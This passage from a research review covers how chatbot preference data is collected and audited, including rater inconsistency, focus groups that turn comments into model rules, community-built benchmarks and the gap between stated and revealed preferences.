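| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
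| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person, scored 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

*From Ghafouri and colleagues. Each example shows one rater's scores.*

In the greeting case, one person used nearly the whole scale for the same few words. The researchers selected all 44 cases in the table for being inconsistent, so the 57 per cent figure for non-attitudes doesn't apply to ratings in general. The overall rate of inconsistency is uncertain. In the main analysis, 20 per cent of 683 similar pairs were inconsistent, while a wider count at the same similarity threshold found 55 per cent of 43,933.

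The categories also depend on the researchers' judgment. They classed all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no plausible preference about them. But a rater might have had one, since PRISM shows people several answers at once and a stock greeting could seem worse than a warmer one. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't observe what raters were thinking, and that an absent preference and a very unstable one can look the same in the data.

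### Two requests to override a reactor

The second test used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100. No one rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for requests with similar meanings, and had to lower the similarity threshold to 0.7, from 0.9 for PRISM. They found seven pairs and judged three to be the same request in different words. In 16.7 per cent of cases, a rater's scores for two equivalent requests were more than 30 points apart.

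One of the three pairs was about a nuclear reactor. The first request was for steps to override the boron controls and rapidly increase reactivity, ignoring alarms. The second was for a plan to maximise power output by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. One rater scored the first 100 and the second 0.

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute this to wording, but the requests may not seem equivalent to someone who knows little about reactors. Unlike "ignoring alarms", "maximise power output" sounds like an engineer's aim. On average, raters scored the first request 15 points higher. On two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, the averages were identical and only 5 per cent of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart.

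In each of the other four pairs, the researchers expected raters to find one request more harmful. In 7.9 per cent of cases, raters scored the other request as more harmful by over 15 points. One rater gave a harm score of 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. Those scores are hard to explain by any value, though a single researcher decided which request in each pair should count as more harmful.

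### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency changes the overall verdict. They grouped the PluriHarms requests by type of harm, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and type:

Inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the type / variance expected in a random selection of that rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means the rater scores similar requests alike. Most raters had an average ratio below 1. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. In simulations, the researchers drew five raters at a time and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Filtering out the inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6 per cent of requests.

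This shows that a safety verdict can depend heavily on whom a developer counts. The raters who were left out didn't necessarily have worse judgment, because the ratio penalises people who draw distinctions. Suppose one request about self-injury comes from somebody who wants to avoid the risks, and another asks for methods. Other things being equal, a rater who scores them 20 and 90 will look less consistent than one who scores both 90, but may have read them more carefully. A strict rater who scores every request about self-harm near 100 will look very consistent, so the link between consistency and strictness may come partly from the formula. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting raters in this way produces better reward models.

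Ghafouri and colleagues argue that errors cancel only if they are equally likely in both directions, whereas the inconsistent raters leaned towards leniency. They are answering the objection that inconsistency is only noise, which would average out over enough raters or which developers could model with extra parameters for each rater. Given the doubts about the ratio, the reactor requests seem a better example of an error that doesn't cancel. The two wordings had different averages, and more raters would give a more precise estimate of that difference without removing it.

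A few careless raters are unlikely to have caused most of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persists among raters who pass attention checks and are consistent on clear-cut items, and that it varies with wording and subject. Careful raters may still have had occasional lapses. One gave the same accurate answer about burying a geocache a score of 89 and later 15, which could easily be a slip. Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so a company couldn't avoid it by selecting raters on those characteristics.

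### Values read off the answers

All these audits start from disagreements, but in *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) tried to measure which values a dataset contains. They drew up seven groups of values from articles in philosophy and related fields, and five researchers assigned one group to each of 6,501 examples from Anthropic's dataset. On a trial set of 200 examples, the researchers agreed closely (0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa).

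Information seeking accounted for 37 per cent of the examples, wisdom and knowledge for 31 per cent, duty and accountability for 10 per cent, and civility and tolerance for 8 per cent. Empathy and helpfulness made up 6 per cent, as did well-being and peace. Justice and human or animal rights made up 3 per cent. Obi and colleagues trained a classifier on these codes and applied it to the whole dataset and two others. People checked 500 of its decisions and found 84 per cent correct. Knowledge was the largest category in all three datasets and justice the smallest.

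In Anthropic's data, the classifier assigned wisdom and knowledge to 33.84 per cent of the answers that raters chose and 33.71 per cent of those they rejected. For justice, both figures were 1.76 per cent. The figures for chosen and rejected answers should differ if the codes captured what raters valued. They hardly differ because a conversation's topic can determine its code. A question about which branch of the military is largest, for example, counts as knowledge whichever reply the rater chose. The chosen and rejected versions of a conversation are also identical up to the last reply, and the classifier processed only about the first 100 words, so in longer conversations it may never have reached the part that differed. For the other two datasets, the researchers didn't use anyone's choices.

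*Value Imprint* therefore measures which topics the conversations cover, so its percentages don't show that raters care more about knowledge than justice. They are still useful to developers, because a reward model trained on few conversations about rights will have little to learn from on that topic. The researchers also found offensive replies among the chosen answers, which should have been removed before training.

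Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, study raters' choices more directly by comparing the two answers in each pair. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences, such as emojis or a refusal, and calculated which were associated with winning, controlling for length. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points on LMArena, a public website where users vote on chatbot answers. In Anthropic's dataset, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered it by 14 points. Developers who mix the two datasets may be training models on conflicting preferences.

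In another dataset, Community Alignment, some raters had explained their choices in writing. Movva and colleagues used a language model to compare 5,000 of these explanations with the differences their method had found. At least one difference matched the rater's explanation in 60 per cent of cases, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen features. So an audit can often, but not always, recover a reason the rater gave.

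Movva and colleagues caution that the features they identify correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them. In Community Alignment, answers that stressed sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The raters may not care about the environment, or they may have found the advice expensive, preachy or irrelevant. A dataset also can't record a preference between views if its answers all take the same one. If every answer to a question about marriage takes a secular view, a religious rater can't choose a religious one.

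### Which disagreements need an interview

Auditors can identify dissent with some confidence when the same raters express a strong preference, repeat it later and show it across many requests. A rater who keeps choosing a refusal over a risky answer, while others keep choosing the answer, is not making random errors. Auditors can also rule out dissent in a few cases, such as that of the rater who gave 47 to a reply that only repeated the user's message. Few datasets allow either conclusion, because in most of them no rater judges the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 per cent of the items in a 10,000-item task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget.

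Raters may understand the task differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Repeated questions won't reveal this, because each rater can answer consistently. Their choices will look like a clash of values even if they would agree about what a frightened patient needs. A developer who mistook this for a disagreement about values might build two versions of the chatbot instead of rewriting the instructions. For large or important datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they interpret the criteria.

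Interviews are also the way to find out whether a rater who changed their mind was careless, torn or responding to something the researchers had missed. An interviewer could ask the person who scored the greeting 10 what was wrong with it. The answer might be a rationalisation, but the interviewer could test it by changing the greeting. Audits can make such interviews affordable by picking out the few dozen pairs and raters worth asking about.

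## What people say about chatbots in focus groups and workshops

Auditors of preference data know which answers raters chose but have to infer why. Other researchers have shown people similar answers and asked them to discuss the answers' faults, usually in groups of fewer than a dozen. A transcript can't be used directly as training data or as a test, so most teams condensed the discussion, for example into a list of rules or marking criteria.

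### The STELA focus groups

Google DeepMind ran eight online focus groups for *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) between December 2022 and March 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. The study recruited 44 people from four historically marginalised groups in the United States (12 women, 9 Latino, 11 African American and 12 Southeast Asian participants) and paid each of them $150. The researchers wanted to know what participants considered harmful in a chatbot, and how rules based on their answers would differ from those developers had written.

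The researchers first asked experts on online abuse to list the stereotypes and insults that each community faces. They then had a language model play both a user trying to get offensive answers and the chatbot replying, which produced hundreds of dialogues for each theme. They picked six to ten of these for each session, leaving out plainly harmless or extremely toxic ones because they wanted cases that people would argue about.

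Before the session, participants rated each dialogue on a seven-point scale from "not appropriate" to "fully appropriate" and wrote down why. They then discussed the dialogues for 90 minutes with a professional moderator. After discussing each dialogue, they rated it again without seeing anyone else's rating. In the first session with each community, the moderator also asked what was missing from the dialogues, and the researchers used the replies to choose material for the second session.

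In one dialogue, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about scholarships for a doctorate at Berkeley. The chatbot says the user is probably eligible, but when the user mentions five years of work as a software engineer, it says the user no longer counts as underprivileged. One participant thought the chatbot should have admitted that it couldn't tell and referred the user to someone who could. Another worried that the answer might discourage a person from pursuing higher education altogether.

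The African American groups discussed an answer that blamed the shortage of African Americans in technology on unequal access to computers. One participant called it "partly correct" but said it ignored the poorer services that states provide to black schools. Women discussed an answer that attributed the wage gap to time taken off to have children, and objected that it left out women who can't or don't want to have children. Scores alone would not have shown that the answers needed more caution, more history and a broader definition of women.

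### From a remark to a rule

Two of the researchers separately sorted the participants' statements into four kinds: approval of an answer, objections to it, suggestions for a better one, and comments on the session itself. They wrote draft rules from the objections and suggestions. For example, when one participant objected that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean", they wrote a rule that the chatbot should not be rude or judgemental towards the user. They compared their lists, kept any rule that either of them had found, and merged similar rules from different sessions. Four outside experts, one for each community, checked the wording against what participants had said. The final list had 38 rules.

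The remark about the judgmental answer concerned specific wording on a specific subject, but the rule leaves out both. A rater applying the rule to a blunt answer about credit card debt must work out again what counts as judgmental. Bergman and colleagues cite earlier research in which overly general rules led to poor agreement between raters. They suggest adding participants' reasons to the raters' guidelines, which would restore some of the lost detail.

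Disagreement with an objection was lost at an earlier step, because the rules came only from objections and suggestions. A participant who defended an answer had no effect on the list, so a single objection could produce a rule even if everyone else in the session thought the answer was fine. This works like a value dam with a threshold of one person in 44, except that a value dam requires a strong objection.

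Merging rules can also make them stricter than anybody asked for. The Southeast Asian groups' rule was that the chatbot should not assume the user's preferences, and the women's rule was that it should not make "too many" assumptions, which allows some. The researchers combined these with a similar Latino rule into a ban on assuming anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions that the user hasn't explicitly stated. Taken literally, the merged rule would stop a chatbot from assuming that someone who asks how to soothe a teething baby is looking after one, a guess the women's rule would have allowed.

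Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask participants to reach a consensus or to write rules themselves. They also note that some rules conflict, for instance when avoiding harm makes an answer less helpful, and that someone still has to decide which rule takes priority.

### Community rules and developers' rules

The researchers compared their list with those that Anthropic published for Claude, Google DeepMind for its research chatbot Sparrow, and Meta for Llama 2. They sorted every rule into one or more of ten categories.

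| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19% | 5% | 17% | 7% |
| Considerate | 13% | 16% | 4% | 0% |
| Humble | 13% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Factual | 11% | 2% | 8% | 7% |
| Harmless | 11% | 30% | 38% | 73% |
| Honest | 11% | 16% | 21% | 0% |
| Formal | 2% | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| Deferential to humanity | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Respectful of human rights | 0% | 11% | 0% | 13% |

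*Share of each list's coded rules, calculated from the counts in Bergman and colleagues.*

Participants in every group wanted unbiased answers. One person in the Latino groups said it would be strange for a chatbot to introduce the United States by mentioning gun violence, and that not all cultures suffer equally from this kind of bias. Participants also repeatedly asked for sources. The developers mostly used "honest" to mean that a chatbot shouldn't pretend to be human or to have abilities it lacks, but participants were more concerned that it shouldn't sound certain about complicated social questions.

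The differences partly reflect what the researchers showed people. Participants discussed dialogues about their own communities, so they often had reason to ask for impartiality. The researchers had removed the most toxic dialogues, and the remaining ones concerned prejudice, so participants had little reason to propose rules about weapons or self-harm. The low figure for harmlessness is therefore poor evidence that these communities worry less about harm than developers do.

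Claude's list scored zero for impartiality partly because Bergman and colleagues counted freedom from discrimination as a human right. The list did address prejudice, since Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles*, gives choosing the least racist or sexist response as an example of its principles. Percentages of rules are also a rough measure of emphasis, because a developer can state one concern in a single broad rule or in several narrow ones.

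The developers' lists are now out of date. Newer models have replaced Sparrow and Llama 2, and in January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of standalone principles with *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that explains the reasons behind its principles. The company calls it the final authority on its vision for the model, and asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for feedback on the text. Anthropic argues that people can't foresee every situation in which a model will apply a rule, so the model needs to know what the rule is for. This applies equally to STELA, where participants gave such explanations but the researchers left them out of the 38 rules.

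The comparison between communities is weaker still, because the numbers are small and the groups discussed different dialogues. Helpfulness made up 27 per cent of the coded rules from the Southeast Asian groups (eight rules) and 10 per cent of those from the women's groups (two rules). Bergman and colleagues suggest that people whose experiences others often dismiss may care more about a chatbot that doesn't presume to know them. This is plausible, but they ran no groups with people outside these communities, so the same wish may be common everywhere. People outside these communities also want sources. The Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation, found wide agreement on this in discussions held in several countries, although participants in Brazil also insisted that the sources include local perspectives.

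### Groups that choose their own criteria

Participants in STELA could react only to dialogues the researchers had picked. In *CALMA*, Soni, Raman and Hadfield-Menell (2025) let people hold their own conversations with a chatbot and decide what to judge it on. Their pilot paid 11 American students at MIT and 15 professionals from India $17 an hour to discuss a history tutor for high school students.

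Participants first learned to label text, using examples from an unrelated subject so that the training wouldn't suggest answers. They then asked the tutor about topics of their choice. The MIT students asked about subjects such as the assassination of Malcolm X, and the Indian group about subjects such as colonial rule and Kashmir. Each participant labelled the replies with the values they saw in them and sorted the labels into clusters. Finally, each group met to agree on a set of dimensions for judging the tutor, with definitions and examples.

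All the MIT students labelled the same reply about Thanksgiving, which traced the holiday to a meal that the Pilgrims shared with the Wampanoag in 1621. Their labels included "factual", "dry", "neutral but nuanced", "incomplete" and "racially biased". These students didn't necessarily disagree, since a reply can be factual and still leave out what colonisation did to the Wampanoag. The MIT students and the Indian participants both used the label "bias", so a developer who only counted labels would have wrongly concluded that the two groups agreed. The students meant racial and cultural framing, while the Indian participants mostly meant religious and colonial bias.

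The MIT group settled on six dimensions and the Indian group on 11. Both lists included sources, empathy and the difficulty of the language. The MIT students added whether the tutor admits what it doesn't know. The Indian group added whether the tutor challenges a false premise in a question and which school of historical thought its answer follows. Neither list contained helpfulness or harmlessness, the two standards Anthropic gave its raters in 2022.

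A dimension specifies what to consider when judging a chatbot's answer, but not which answer to prefer. One MIT participant said that a tutor should obviously name George Washington to an American pupil who asks about the first president, but was less sure how it should answer a question about who invented printing. Another had learned at school that it was Gutenberg, and only later heard about earlier printing in Korea and China. The group could agree that geographic breadth matters without deciding how much of it a pupil should get, so CALMA makes agreement easier partly by postponing disagreement about such preferences. One participant was relieved not to have to find political consensus with strangers, but added that a value often becomes apparent only when people take different positions on it.

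Soni and colleagues don't present the lists as the views of Americans or Indians. Neither group was a representative sample, men were over-represented in both, and no participant was a high school student. Only six MIT students came to their final discussion, held in person, while 12 Indian participants held theirs online and lost time to technical problems. This may explain why the Indian list is longer. It has separate entries for specificity and completeness, although an answer must cover all key aspects of the matter to meet either definition. A group with more time might have combined them.

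The researchers also influenced the results, despite trying not to. Early participants used labels such as "summary" and "introduction", and produced labels about values only after the researchers revised the training to teach them what counted as a value.

### When a chatbot lets its user down

For *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) recruited, through personal contacts, 12 academic researchers who used language models as research assistants to varying degrees. Two weeks before a workshop, participants received a diary to record any moment when a reply didn't fit the situation, what they had wanted and what they did about it. In four workshops of about three hours each, participants discussed two diary entries each, identified which values had been at risk, and designed ways for a user to respond. The organisers didn't provide a list of values, to avoid suggesting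 answers.

Most of the complaints were practical. The chatbots had invented sources, called code fixes "bulletproof" when they didn't work, and taken longer to instruct than doing the task by hand. Some complaints were more serious. One participant asked about movements against slavery and got mostly American material. Another asked for advice on protecting distressed interviewees and was told that a study excluding people in the middle of a mental health crisis would not reflect lived experience. A few participants had no complaints.

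People rarely named a value until something had gone wrong. In discussion, they traced their complaints to values such as research integrity, intellectual humility, care for other people and sustainability. One group found that two of these values conflicted, because getting a more reliable answer might use more energy.

The researchers grouped the proposed responses into four roles for users:

- A *calibrator* adjusts the answers, for instance with sliders that trade one value against another.
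- A *sensemaker* examines where an answer comes from, perhaps on a world map that shows which countries it draws on.
- A *boundary setter* decides when not to use the chatbot, and might want a daily limit.
- A *community steward* shares what works with other users, for example in a common library of prompts.

The boundary setter is the most interesting of these for anyone who trains models on comparisons, because a rater who sees two answers to a request about vulnerable interviewees can pick the more careful one but can't say that the researcher shouldn't have asked a chatbot. Participants who discussed such work saw withdrawing from chatbot use as a deliberate choice that protected the people they studied.

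The findings come from a small and unusual group, and Arzberger and colleagues present them as exploratory. Participants often struggled to identify the value behind their irritation with a reply, and to turn a value into a feature that a designer could build. The researchers analysed mainly the diaries and designs rather than the full transcripts. They chose not to measure agreement between coders because they regarded different readings as legitimate. That choice is defensible for generating ideas, but it makes the themes harder for outsiders to check than those of the plaza study, which published its coding manual.

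### A health test built from interviews

Discussions like these can also produce tests that developers can use directly. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) describe how they built Samiksha, a test of health advice for Indian users. They interviewed representatives of five Indian health organisations, four of which had already deployed chatbots. The researchers had planned to collect example questions and ideal answers, but quickly switched to freer conversations because these brought out more of what the organisations knew.

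The interviews yielded eight topics, such as maternal health and care for older relatives. Fifteen paid workers, all regular chatbot users, then wrote 810 questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, drawing on their own concerns. One question was about what a family should do when older women at home want a baby breastfed immediately after birth but the hospital's doctors prevent it. Another was whether papaya leaves help against dengue fever. An example question from the organisers was about a patient whose gynaecologist tells her mother everything. Exam questions for doctors would probably leave out the family's disagreement with the hospital and the gynaecologist's disclosures to the mother, but a useful answer has to deal with both.

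The organisations disagreed about what makes a good answer. One favoured reassurance, even if slightly optimistic, along with directions to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. The organisations also reported that community health workers liked short answers, while patients and carers preferred longer, more comforting ones. Hamna and colleagues condensed this advice into four criteria: clarity, helpfulness, accuracy, and a balance of completeness and brevity. Workers marked each answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on each criterion and recorded a spoken explanation. They also compared answers in pairs.

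This made the test usable, but it left out some of what matters in a reply. None of the four criteria covers the choice between reassurance and complete facts, so each worker had to settle it alone. The organisations had also said that a good chatbot should begin by asking for missing details, but Hamna and colleagues tested single replies, and no criterion covers follow-up questions. The spoken explanations preserve some of what the marks leave out, but someone has to listen to them to recover it.

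The workers preferred answers from Alibaba's Qwen3 to those from the Indian model Sarvam-M, and liked Meta's Llama 3.1 least. Hamna and colleagues also had GPT-4o and Sarvam-M score the answers. Both gave nearly everything high scores. Their scores had a correlation of 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the workers' scores. Disagreement among the workers would also lower the correlation with their scores, and newer models may agree more with the workers. But a company relying only on GPT-4o would have ranked Sarvam-M above Qwen3.

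The researchers' examples influenced the workers' questions. For instance, a sample question about snakebite led to several about rat bites. The workers also found accuracy hard to judge, which is a serious limitation in a health test. Hamna and colleagues recommend that experts assess it separately. Fourteen of the 15 people who wrote the questions had at least an undergraduate education, so they may not share the concerns of the poorer and more rural patients such organisations often serve.

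### How common a view is and whether it improves a model

Like the small interview studies in value sensitive design, focus groups are better at explaining an objection than at showing how many people share it. Participants also influence one another. If five people in a session nod at a remark about missing sources, they may have already held that view or found the remark persuasive. STELA's private ratings before and after discussion are a sensible way to detect such shifts, although a shift could mean that someone learned something or just gave in to the group. Soni and colleagues warn that group discussions can reproduce the power relations of the surrounding society, and suggest smaller sessions for people whom others might talk over.

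None of these teams trained a model on what participants said, so their studies provide no evidence that doing so improves a model's behaviour. Bergman and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether community rules prevent more harm than developers' rules. Soni and colleagues propose a direct test, in which people from the same population compare a model trained on their group's dimensions with one trained on conventional data. A few public consultations have included training a model on the results.

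Community rules may also be bad. Bergman and colleagues had the whole list reviewed for safety, legal standards and human rights, and the reviewers found tensions between these and what participants wanted. The researchers left the published list unchanged because it was meant to record participants' views. They argue that a developer should sometimes defer to experts, but don't say who should decide when to do so.

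### Who benefits from taking part

Bergman and colleagues warn that participation can be "extractive", meaning that a company takes a community's knowledge to improve a product that mainly benefits the company. Their own study could face the same criticism, because participants received a reasonable fee but didn't write the rules, choose the final dialogues or control what Google DeepMind did with the results. Bergman and colleagues admit the process was not fully participatory and recommend giving people more say over the dialogues and rules in future.

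Hamna and colleagues paid their workers 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each evaluation, but paid the five health organisations nothing. They kept the interviews short because the organisations had little time, and they plan to introduce payment as the project grows. Payment would compensate participants for their time but give them no control over the result. If an organisation asked for follow-up questions and the criteria left them out, it could reasonably question why it had been consulted.

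The Collective Intelligence Project's *Community Models* reports that groups were enthusiastic about writing constitutions for their own models but didn't use the chatbots much afterward. Arzberger and colleagues see a risk in asking users to correct a chatbot as they go, because this shifts the company's work onto people who may not have the time or desire to do it. Several of their participants said they wouldn't always want to step in when a chatbot went wrong, and one had no interest in learning to write better prompts.

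## Whether people reward the qualities they say they want

Discussion groups show what people ask of a chatbot, but not whether they would choose an answer with those qualities over a longer or friendlier one. To find out, researchers need to compare what people say they want with the answers those same people choose. The PRISM dataset, which Ghafouri and colleagues searched for inconsistent scores, contains both.

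Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people how important it was that a chatbot be factual, safe, creative and so on. Most then held several conversations. In each one, up to four models answered the person's opening message, and the person scored each answer. After each conversation they rated their favourite opening answer on the same qualities, and said how much each quality had influenced their choice.

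### Survey answers and reasons for single choices

Participants' survey responses correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for their choices. Those reasons matched their opinions of the chosen answer much better. For example, people who thought an answer was well written usually said they had chosen it for its writing. This link was much weaker for safety, so a safer answer may have had little advantage.

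Kirk and colleagues suggest several explanations, using safety as their example. Participants may have overstated how much they care about safety, which is the only explanation that would make their survey answer wrong. They may have paid more attention to other things once they read real answers. They may care about safety but have found none of the answers safe, or have asked about something where safety didn't come up. The study may also have changed what they wanted, since a provocative chatbot can be interesting to try for an hour.

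### Three ways to measure a quality

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used PRISM to test whether people's stated priorities predict how they score answers. They analysed 29,347 opening answers from 21 models, scored by 1,396 participants. They compared only answers to the same message from the same person, so generous raters and easy questions couldn't distort the results. In a typical conversation, the highest and lowest scores were 52 points apart on a 100-point scale.

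Most participants called nearly everything important, so the researchers used relative priorities, which measure how far a person's rating of one quality is above or below that person's own average. In simplified form, their model is

score = Σ (β + γ × priority) × quality + other terms

The sum covers all the qualities. For each quality, β is the credit an average participant gives it, and γ is the extra credit given by someone who ranks it one standard deviation higher among their priorities. The other terms account for differences between conversations, models and positions on the screen. If people reward what they say they want, γ should be positive.

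The result depends on how one measures the quality of an answer. Chen and colleagues tried three ways:

- A *text feature* is something a computer can calculate from the answer, such as the number of cautionary phrases.
- A *perception-weighted score* combines 12 text features, giving more weight to those that best predicted whether other participants thought an answer had the quality.
- A *reputation score* is the average opinion other participants had of the model that wrote the answer. The person giving the score never saw it.

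The researchers worked out the perception weights and reputations from a random half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

| Quality | Importance in the survey | Importance to the choice | Text feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and relevant | 89.6 | 82.6 | Similarity in meaning to the request |
| Factual and informative | 88.7 | 79.4 | Numbers and capitalised words |
| Well written | 86.8 | 82.6 | Absence of defects such as cut-off sentences |
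| Safe | 80.5 | 72.1 | Cautionary phrases |
| Several viewpoints | 76.0 | 66.0 | Phrases such as "on the other hand" |
| Creative | 69.8 | 62.1 | Variety of vocabulary |
| Reflects my values | 54.2 | 67.0 | Similarity to the participant's self-description |

*Average ratings out of 100, from Chen and colleagues.*

Personal values are the only quality that participants rated higher, on average, as a reason for preferring a response than in the survey. But the average of 67 leaves out many conversations in which values didn't matter, because participants could mark a quality as not applicable. They did so for values in 21 per cent of conversations on topics they chose themselves.

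### The weight on length

Chen and colleagues also measured five features that the survey hadn't mentioned, and one of them, length, had the largest weight of all 12. Participants scored an answer 5.6 points higher when it was one standard deviation longer, with the other features held constant. The same increase in relevance to the request raised the score by 3.7 points, and in the use of lists and headings it raised the score by 1.9. Refusals and reminders that the writer was an AI lowered the score by 2.1 points. Cautionary phrases made almost no difference (0.05 points), although participants had rated safety at 80.5 in the survey.

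Someone who asks for informative answers and then picks the longer one may be consistent, because the extra length may be useful information rather than padding. Kirk and colleagues had told the models to keep their answers to about 50 words, so an extra sentence may have contained the fact a participant was looking for. Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, but nobody checked whether those answers really were more informative.

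Participants rewarded length in newer models too. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the original participants two years later to talk to versions of Meta's Llama. Each additional 100 characters in an opening answer multiplied the odds that a participant would choose it by 1.57. Of the returning participants, 92 per cent agreed that the instructions they had written for an ideal chatbot in 2023 still reflected their preferences.

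### When priorities predicted scores

How much participants prioritized a quality over others didn't predict how much credit they gave to text features, but it did predict higher scores for models with a reputation for that quality.

| Measure of the quality | Extra credit, measured separately | Extra credit, all three measures together |
|---|---|---|
| Text feature | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Perception-weighted score | 0.42 | 0.33 |
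| Reputation score | 0.93 | 0.85 |

*Average γ across the seven qualities, in rating points, from Chen and colleagues. The figures for text features are not statistically distinguishable from zero.*

People who put safety first gave extra credit to models that others considered safe, rather than to good models in general. Chen and colleagues checked this because a model with a good reputation for one quality usually had a good reputation for the others (the average correlation was 0.92). When they paired each priority with the reputation for a different quality, such as priority for safety with reputation for creativity, the average effect fell from 0.93 to −0.06.

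The link was strongest for helpfulness (1.50) and good writing (1.43). It was too weak to distinguish from zero for creativity (0.31) and personal values (0.17). The result for values is unsurprising, because a model that reflects one person's values may not reflect another's, which makes other people's opinions a poor measure of this quality.

The effect is small even where it is clear. If one participant ranks a quality one standard deviation above their average and another ranks it one below, the figure of 0.85 implies that they would differ by 1.7 points in the extra credit they give a model whose reputation is one standard deviation better.

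### Written requests about length

After each conversation, participants also described in their own words what would have made it better. Chen and colleagues searched these comments with a set of word patterns and found that 7 per cent of participants had asked at least once for shorter answers and 24 per cent for longer ones.

Participants who asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less than those who asked for longer ones. A one-standard-deviation difference in these requests went with a 0.78-point difference in the credit they gave length. Taken literally, the estimate implies that someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would give length roughly no credit. The link held for requests from earlier conversations alone, so participants weren't merely explaining scores they had already given. Adding their relative priorities from the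 survey did not detectably improve the prediction.

The evidence has some weaknesses. The word patterns caught only about a fifth of the requests that an independent reader identified, and about a quarter of their matches were wrong. Requests also had no clear link to the scores in the same conversation. This is odd, but it may be because participants commented on the whole conversation while the scores covered only its opening answers.

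### How much personal information helps

Chen and colleagues tested whether information about a person can predict which answer that person will prefer. They started with a general model that used the same weights for everyone and put 65.8 per cent of pairs in the right order. They then added different kinds of information about each person.

| Information added | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
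|---|---|
| Written feedback from the person's other conversations | +0.13 |
| The person's liking for particular models | +0.13 |
| The person's description of an ideal chatbot | +0.06 |
| Survey priorities, combined with reputations | +0.02 |
| Feature weights learned from the person's other scores | −0.02 |
| Reasons from the person's other conversations | −0.17 |
| Survey priorities, combined with text features | −0.23 |
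| Demographic details and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| *A better general model, with no personal information* | +1.11 |

*From Chen and colleagues.*

An improvement of 0.13 percentage points means one more correct prediction in about 770. Written feedback was the only kind of personal information that improved predictions by an amount statistically distinguishable from zero, and the researchers didn't correct for making 12 comparisons.

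Even so, Chen and colleagues found lasting differences in how much individuals reward length. If those differences follow a normal distribution, their estimates imply that about nine people in 100 prefer the shorter of two otherwise similar answers. It is difficult to identify these people. Half of the participants had six conversations or fewer, and estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations correlated at only 0.02. In simulations with real differences of this size, the correlation was almost as low.

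The table also gives developers little reason to watch what people do instead of asking them. Weights learned from a person's own scores didn't improve the predicted rankings any more than the survey did, though they slightly improved predictions of the scores themselves.

### Readers' tastes in fiction

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with creative writing. Sixty readers said how much they read, why, which genres they enjoyed and how much they cared about qualities such as rich language or a surprising plot. Each then read 100 pairs of 150-word passages and picked the one they preferred from each pair. The passages came from novels, poems, short stories, an online writing forum and language models.

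For each reader, the researchers trained a separate program on 90 of the reader's choices and tested it on the other ten. The best method predicted 75.7 per cent of the choices correctly. Methods that used readers' survey answers scored between 50 and 63 per cent, while guessing would score 50. Chung and colleagues conclude that stated tastes were of limited use. They suggest that the questions may have missed something, 60 readers may have been too few, or people's statements may have contradicted their choices.

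The true gap is probably much smaller. The researchers trained the best program for ten rounds and kept the round that scored highest on the test. With only ten choices in a test, the highest score partly reflects luck. Someone who guessed at random ten separate times and kept the best score would average about 74 per cent. Successive rounds of training resemble each other, so the real inflation must be smaller, but the figure of 75.7 is not a reliable estimate.

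A simpler method that didn't select rounds this way was 62.4 per cent accurate when predicting from a reader's own choices. A language model that received only the reader's survey answers and demographic details was 61.4 per cent accurate. On these figures, asking readers about themselves worked about as well as observing their choices. However, the language model may have relied partly on general knowledge of what readers like. When given no information about the readers, it predicted the majority's choices about as well as the best trained program, which scored 67.7 per cent.

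Some stated tastes clearly matched choices. All nine readers in one group whose choices favoured suspense had said they liked crime, mystery or thrillers. But the survey did not capture a preference most readers shared. When one passage came from a person and the other from a language model, only six of the 60 readers preferred the human writing more often than the model's.

### Why statements and choices differ

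People may know what they want but have trouble putting it into words. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with 267 people. Participants made 13 choices between lotteries for real money, wrote instructions for an AI that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 new choices. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74 per cent of the new choices from the earlier ones and 71 per cent from the instructions. When an AI wrote the instructions instead, they predicted the new choices about as well as the earlier choices did. Written instructions can therefore contain the necessary information, but people often leave it out.

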